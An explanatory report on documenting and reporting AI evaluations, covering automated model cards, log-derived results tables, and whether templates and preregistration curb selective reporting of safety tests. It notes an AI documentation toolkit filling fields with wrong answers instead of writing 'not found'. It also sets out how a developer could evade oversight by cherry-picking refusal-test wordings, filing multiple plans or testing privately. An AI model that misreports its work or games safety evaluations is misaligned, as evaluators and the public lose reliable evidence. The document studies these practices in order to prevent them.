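Test logs contain numbers and settings but little about a benchmark's purpose or limitations. Some teams use language models to describe these from papers, websites and code. One argument for this is that people describe them badly. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those gave identical text. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for card-writing software, cites evidence from an earlier system that automation can make cards more complete.

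Auto-BenchmarkCard supplies the benchmark descriptions in *Evaluation Cards*. It collects information from a benchmark's catalogue entry, Hugging Face page and research paper. A language model then turns this information into a card with fixed sections, such as purpose, method and limitations, and another tool adds possible risks.

The system then checks the card. A language model splits it into short statements, and a search tool finds relevant passages in the source material. A program called FactReasoner gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the passages support the statement, a score near 0 means they contradict it, and a score around 0.5 means they are inconclusive. The system flags statements with low scores, and a language model rewrites them or a person corrects them.

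This check helps catch invented facts, but it only compares the card with the sources, so it can't catch mistakes the benchmark's creators made. It also can't detect important omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass. The same could happen with a refusal test if a card truthfully mentioned wording A but left out the other four. The paper doesn't report how often the finished cards are correct.

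NVIDIA reports test results for its own system in *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit*. The toolkit reads a model's code, settings files and documentation, and uses a language model to fill in a model card with sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. In NVIDIA's tests on public models, the toolkit completed 91% of the fields, and 76% of the completed fields were correct, so roughly one in five of all fields contained a wrong answer. The accuracy figures in NVIDIA's table of results are higher, from about 80% to 92%, possibly because the table covers only the overview part of each card.

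NVIDIA then removed the documentation, leaving the toolkit with only the code and settings. Across five models, the toolkit completed 61% of the fields, and accuracy fell to 28%. The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because NVIDIA calculated the earlier figure as a share of the completed fields and the 28% as a share of the fields it could verify. But the fall is large enough to suggest that the toolkit mostly restates what people have already written.

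NVIDIA says that the toolkit writes "not found" instead of guessing when it lacks information. That is the right policy, but about a quarter of the completed fields in the first test were wrong, so the toolkit doesn't always follow it. A wrong entry is worse than a gap because readers have no reason to check it. Developers would do better to copy the scores from the log with ordinary software and use a language model only to draft descriptions, which a person then checks against the sources.

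### Which errors a log-fed table prevents

Copying errors are the easiest to prevent. An employee might type 4.5% instead of 5.4%, or take the rate from an older dataset with a similar name. Software that reads `results.scores` won't swap the digits, and it can reject a log if the dataset name or test version differs from the one in the report.

Outdated numbers are a similar problem. *Evaluation Cards* reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in its main text. If software had filled in both result counts from the same data, they would have matched.

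Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card because it described a change in grading that the published runs did not yet include. The scores were accurate for those runs, so a table filled from the logs would have shown the same numbers. Readers would have seen the mistake only if the description of the grading had also come from the log, or if somebody had compared the text with the log's `scorers` field.

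OpenAI misconfigured a test of health questions for the GPT-6 Astra card. A table filled from the logs would not have prevented the error, because the harness would have recorded the wrong settings and the template would have printed the wrong scores. A reviewer might have noticed the problem sooner if the table had shown the settings beside the scores. Once OpenAI had repeated the test, software could also have updated every table that used the old scores.

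The same limit applies to any flawed test. If the grader in the refusal test marks harmful answers as safe whenever they include a warning, the log will contain hundreds of wrong marks, and the totals in the table will be wrong even though the addition is correct. An automatic link helps only if somebody follows it and reads the answers.

### Logs that nobody sees

A developer could also alter a log before publishing it. UK AISI warns users about running code from other people's logs, because whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. The warning is about computer security, but the same reasoning applies to logs used as evidence. A checksum shows whether a file has changed since the developer published the checksum, but not whether the original was genuine. An outsider would have to run the test or watch it run to confirm that it was.

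Some tests leave no log. An employee might try 50 phrasings in an ordinary chat window, notice which ones the model refuses, and write the official test accordingly. The harness would record only the official test.

Logs that a developer withholds are the greater problem for selective reporting. The developer of the refusal test could run each wording as a separate test and submit only the log for wording A. That log would show 200 samples, no errors and no missing settings, and would pass every automatic check described here. Meta could likewise have published a flawless record for one of the 27 model variants it tested privately on Chatbot Arena. Run identifiers are unique but not consecutive, so the missing runs would leave no gap in the numbering.

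## Whether templates and preregistration reduce selective reporting

A plan filed before the test would expose those missing runs, because readers would know which logs to expect. A reporting template with an entry for every run could also expose them. Medical researchers have used checklists and public registration for decades, and psychologists have adopted similar methods, so there is some evidence from those fields about how well they work, but much less from AI.

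### What a template and a plan each contribute

A template makes an omission visible only if one of its fields covers it. If the template for the invented refusal test has a single field called "unsafe rate", the developer can truthfully enter 3%, the rate for wording A, and complete the template without reporting the rate for any other wording.

Preregistration defines what counts as an omission. If the developer's plan lists wordings A to E and the template requires a rate for each planned wording, a report that gives only the rate for wording A has four empty cells. To fill them, the developer has to publish the overall rate of 5.4% and the range from 3% to 9%.

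| Arrangement | Most flattering result the developer can publish without a false statement or a visible gap |
|---|---|
| No template and no plan | 3% |
| Template with one field for the unsafe rate | 3% |
| Template that asks for every wording the developer tried | 5.4%, with the range |
| Public plan that names all five wordings, but no template | 5.4%, if somebody compares the report with the plan |
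| Public plan and a template that asks for every planned wording | 5.4%, with the range |

A template that requires developers to list every wording they tried relies on them to answer honestly. It still helps, because a developer that doesn't mention four of the wordings it tried has only left something out, but entering "1" under "number of wordings tried" would be a lie. The longer checklist in *Evaluation Cards* includes a similar question about whether anybody ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results.

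In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue that forms completed after a test are not enough. Commercial developers have a strong incentive to report only the tests, comparisons and measures that make their systems look good, and a tidy factsheet written afterwards can make such choices look respectable. *PREP-Eval* proposes that evaluators file a plan before testing, as researchers do for clinical trials.

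### Reporting checklists in medical journals

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. It dates from 1996, and hundreds of medical journals endorse it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of all the studies the team could find on whether endorsement led to fuller reports. They found 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials.

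One review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five differences were statistically significant at a strict 1% threshold. The largest of these was in allocation concealment, the practice of hiding the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrol people. Tr



ials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately (99% interval 25% to 161%). They were also about 60% more likely to explain how the researchers chose the sample size and how they generated the random order.

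None of the evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random. Journals that endorse a checklist may have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have improved over time for other reasons. Three of the review's five authors led the group that produces CONSORT. But the review counted a journal as an endorser even if the journal only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, so the results may understate what an enforced checklist could achieve.

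The larger problem for safety reports is that the reviewers measured completeness. A trial report can describe its methods fully and still leave out an outcome that went badly. Similarly, a developer could describe the items, grader and settings for wording A perfectly and omit the other four wordings.

Authors may also mark checklist items as reported when the paper omits them. Dozens of medical journals now require authors to submit a completed checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?* An editor has to compare the checklist with the paper to find out whether the information is there.

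### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration targets selective reporting more directly, because researchers have to name their main outcome publicly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, that tested drugs or supplements for heart disease.

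| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm on the main outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |
| Included a diagram that accounted for all participants | 17% | 56% |

A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries, so researchers who choose the main outcome afterwards have several chances to find a benefit. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been allowed to make it the main outcome, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have claimed a benefit, almost exactly the same share as before 2000.

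This pattern fits selective reporting very well, but it doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods. They also thought bias from industry funding was an unlikely cause, since it would tend to produce more positive results. They acknowledged an argument that fewer effective drugs were in development, which could explain some of the decline.

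Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, so the researchers registered those trials when they were already under way. They may well have chosen the main outcome years earlier in a private protocol, but readers can't confirm this from the registry entry alone.

The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined a wider set of 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

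### Switched outcomes and registered reports

Registration does little to reduce selective reporting if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, made that comparison for new trials in five leading medical journals. Most of the reports left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about each case, but the journals did not publish most of the letters.

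COMPare's results show that outsiders can detect outcome switching when they have a plan to compare the papers with. People who read system cards today have no such plan. COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so its results don't show whether registration made switching rarer.

Some psychology journals go further with registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result can't stop publication. Anne Scheel and colleagues found that registered reports supported their main hypothesis far less often than ordinary psychology papers did.

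The lower success rate of registered reports is what one would expect if selection inflates the rate in ordinary papers. However, researchers choose the format, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. A developer could copy both parts by filing its plan and promising to publish the result whether or not it releases the model.

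None of these studies used random assignment, which a firm causal conclusion would require. The evidence makes it plausible that registration reduces selective reporting, particularly because Kaplan and Irvin could identify the other outcomes that researchers might have chosen. It does not provide a reliable estimate of how large the effect is, and it is even less informative about how large the effect would be at an AI company.

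### Checklists and unused fields in AI

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also uses a checklist. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and its organisers reported that more authors shared their code. The conference had started to encourage code sharing more strongly at the same time, so the checklist's effect is unclear. More code sharing also doesn't show that authors reported their results more completely.

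Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, write that checklists have limited effectiveness because they rely on self-report. The objection is reasonable, but the work they cite is about ethics in design, so it is weak evidence about how test results are reported.

A small count from Singapore suggests that asking for thresholds is not enough to get them published. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they used. In a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, a software developer reports reading all 29 case studies published from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and being able to work out the decision rule in only three. Only one gave a number. The developer is raising money for a tool that records such thresholds, and so has an interest in a low count, but has published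 the judgement on each case study for others to check. The count can't show whether the request had any effect, because it included no comparison with case studies written without one.

Preregistration is rarer still in the public record. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The formats that the system draws on have no matching field, so the software had nowhere to find a link. The team also deliberately left plans and pilot runs to separate preregistration systems. Some AI evaluations may therefore have been preregistered, but readers can't get from a published score to the plan.

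### The PREP-Eval protocol

PREP-Eval is a protocol for the whole of an evaluation. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, divide the work into six phases:

1. State the purpose, the system or method under evaluation, and what would count as success.
2. Choose and justify a test method, and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and submit it to a repository that records the time.
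4. Run pilot tests, then collect and clean the full data.
5. Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Draw conclusions, then file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The final report matters most for reducing selective reporting. In the refusal test, the developer would have to explain there why it dropped wording E, and readers could judge the reason.

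PREP-Eval lets evaluators change the protocol after the pilot tests and the analysis plan after a first look at the full data. Sometimes they should, for instance if the grader misreads one kind of answer. But a developer could also see that wording E gives the worst result and then decide that it is unrepresentative. PREP-Eval does not forbid this, so it protects against selective reporting only if the developer records the change and somebody reads the record.

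Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a search for prompts that lead GPT-3 to make false statements and a test of a customer service agent. The examples illustrate how to use the protocol but can't show whether it reduces selective reporting, because they include no comparison between evaluations that used it and evaluations that did not.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

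Ordinary preregistration has a weakness when the subject is an existing language model. A researcher can run the test in an afternoon, see the result and then register a plan that is sure to succeed, whereas a medical researcher can't know the result of a trial before treating the patients.

Thomas and colleagues propose a way around this for research that uses language models to label or judge data. Their concern is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Under their protocol, the researcher uses current models to choose the prompts and settings, registers these with a list of eligible future models, and then runs the study on the first eligible model that a company releases. Because that model isn't available when the prompts are registered, the researcher can't tune the prompts to it.

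They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 had been written by AI, which should be zero because chatbots were not yet widely available. The second was how often, in 100 pairs of days from a food diary, the second day had fewer calories than the first. The true rate was about 50%. They put both questions to 20 models under 11 configurations, some with wording that nudged the model towards the false conclusion.

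The last row below comes from a count of the individual results they published.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | About 50% |
| Result that counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| All valid results that were not false findings | 174 of 197 (88%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |

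The protocol would therefore have blocked nearly three-quarters of the false findings. Thomas and colleagues also followed it, registering their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

The last row of the table helps to interpret these figures. In the food diaries, a configuration that had given a false finding on one model gave another on the next 27% of the time, barely above the 24% rate for all results, so finding such a configuration gave almost no advantage on the next model. In the peer reviews, false findings recurred 26% of the time, against 12% for all results, so some of the advantage carried over.

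Chance probably explains many of the false findings in the food diaries. A fair coin tossed 100 times has about a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. Thomas and colleagues note that a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 184 did. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, so the 72.7% is weak evidence of how well the protocol would stop a strong, deliberate manipulation.

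The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false findings when a researcher tried to game it by registering the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had misled the most models so far. When only one company's models were eligible, it blocked at least half, though some of those comparisons had very few cases. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the food diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second test on the same model did.

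Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough to prevent false findings. A researcher free to search across configurations could still have found one with four of the six models released after the registration. The median wait was only about ten days.

An outside tester could use this method almost unchanged for safety reports. It could register its harmful requests and wordings, then run them on whichever model a company released next. But a developer can use its own model for months before release, so it would have to file the plan before it had a version worth testing, or let somebody else run the test.

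### A plan for the refusal test

Thomas and colleagues provide a template with eight fields, based on the form used by AsPredicted, a website that stores time-stamped research plans. The version below adapts it to the invented refusal test, and all its details are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Existing data | The developer has not run these requests on any version of the new model and has not finished training it. |
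| Question and eligible model | Does the new model give unsafe help in fewer than 5% of answers? The test will use the first version that the developer offers to the public. |
| Outcome | Unsafe answers divided by all marked answers, across wordings A to E. |
| Conditions | The attached file contains all 1,000 prompts and the grader's instructions. Temperature is 0 and the maximum length is 2,000 tokens. There is no system prompt. |
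| Analysis | The overall rate decides the verdict. The report will also give the rate for each wording and a 95% interval grouped by request. |
| Exclusions | The harness will resend a failed prompt once. If more than 10 answers are still missing, there will be no verdict. |
| Sample | All 200 requests in all five wordings. |
| Other | The developer will publish the result even if it delays or cancels the release. It will label any further test as unplanned. |

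The entries are specific enough for a stranger to tell whether the developer kept to them. Thomas and colleagues recommend this standard for the choice of model, and it suits the other fields too. It also rules out empty entries in the analysis field, such as "We will assess the results in context", which no result could contradict.

A plan of this kind still lets the developer run unplanned tests. If its staff notice that most unsafe answers concern fraud, they can run more tests on fraud and report the results. Because the plan doesn't list those tests, readers can tell that the idea came from the data and needs a fresh test.

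### What a published hash proves

Developers may not want to publish their plans early, for fear of misuse or contamination. A hash lets them commit to a plan while keeping it private. It is the same kind of code as the checksums that protect test logs, and it works like this:

1. The developer saves the plan as a file.
2. Software calculates the file's hash, a short code.
3. The developer sends the code to an independent service, which signs it with the date and time.
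4. The developer runs the test.
5. The developer publishes the plan with the report or gives it to a trusted body. Anyone who has the plan can calculate the code again and compare it with the dated one.

Nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same code under SHA-256, a common method, so a plan whose code matches one recorded earlier must have existed in exactly that form when the code was recorded. An outsider could guess the text of a short, predictable plan and check the guesses against the code, so the developer should add a line of random characters to the plan before computing its code.

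PRML, the tool in the Manifund funding request, puts nine fields into such a file and obtains the timestamp. It can work with Inspect. Its developer claims only that it proves the pass mark came before the run. It can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run that followed, and by late August 2026 no customer had completed a paid trial.

An assurance company told the developer that the company's assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. Separate proof of this may add little for the company's clients, but it would matter more to outsiders who have no reason to trust the company or its clients.

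The project also shows how a change of plan can stay visible. Its developer set a public deadline of 1 December 2026 for outside adoption of the tool, then moved it to 1 February 2027 and widened the definition of success. The funding page lists both changes and the reasons for them. Readers may find the new target too easy, but they can see that it replaced an earlier one.

A matching hash does not prove that the developer of the refusal test filed the plan before seeing any results. The developer could run all five wordings on Monday, file a plan for wording A on Tuesday and run wording A again on Wednesday. The hash would still match, and the plan would predate the published run. A matching hash also does not prove that the developer followed the plan, used the model named in it or recorded the answers correctly.

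### Ways round a plan, and who could notice

A developer could also file many plans and reveal only the one that succeeds. If the model's true unsafe rate is 6% and passing requires a measured rate below 5%, a test that sends 200 requests once each would pass by luck about 23% of the time. A developer that filed five such plans, each with its own 200 requests, would get at least one pass about 74% of the time.

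Thomas and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the registries' safeguards. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period. These safeguards would not work on hashes alone, because two almost identical plans have completely different hashes. A registry of hashes would have to number each developer's plans and require the developer to reveal all of them by a fixed date.

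Different people would have to look for each kind of evasion, and most of them would need something that the public doesn't have.

| Evasion | Who could notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a planned result | Any reader | The plan and the report |
| Filing several plans | The registry | A list of all the developer's plans |
| Testing privately before filing | An outside evaluator or regulator inside the company | Internal logs and records of computer use |
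| Departing from the plan during the run | An outside evaluator | The full test log, or a seat beside the testers |
| Filling fields with empty phrases | A reviewer, before the test | Authority to send the plan back |

Private testing is the hardest to rule out. METR now has access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, which might let it search for earlier runs, but it could still miss an informal trial in a chat window. A simpler remedy is for an outside evaluator to write the prompts and keep them secret until the run, so the developer can't test them first and select among them.

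Regulators have some of the necessary powers. The EU's AI Office receives evaluation results that the public does not see, and it could also ask for the plan and its filing date. In California, a developer that ran other tests and denied it might be making a materially false statement, if the tests concerned catastrophic risk. A voluntary template is not legally enforceable, and COMPare's experience suggests that complaints from outsiders can be easy to ignore.

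### How to test a template in AI

No published study appears to have tested whether a template or a preregistered plan reduces selective reporting in AI safety reports. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Thomas and colleagues on research results. The team tried out the misleading configurations itself and did not observe how people behave when they have a product to release.

A government institute could directly test whether templates and preregistration reduce selective reporting. It would take, say, 60 safety evaluations at several companies, randomly assign half to a template with a preregistered plan, and let the testers report the others as usual. It would collect the complete logs from all 60 under a promise of confidentiality and compare each published result with its log, recording how many runs, wordings or settings were missing and how much better the published score looked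 than the full set of results.

Because there are few developers, assigning the template to individual evaluations rather than whole companies would give a larger sample. However, staff who had used the template once might follow it in their other reports, which would make it look less effective than it is. Companies might also report more honestly in both groups if they knew the institute held their logs. The institute could estimate this second effect by comparing these reports with the companies' earlier ones, if the old logs still existed.
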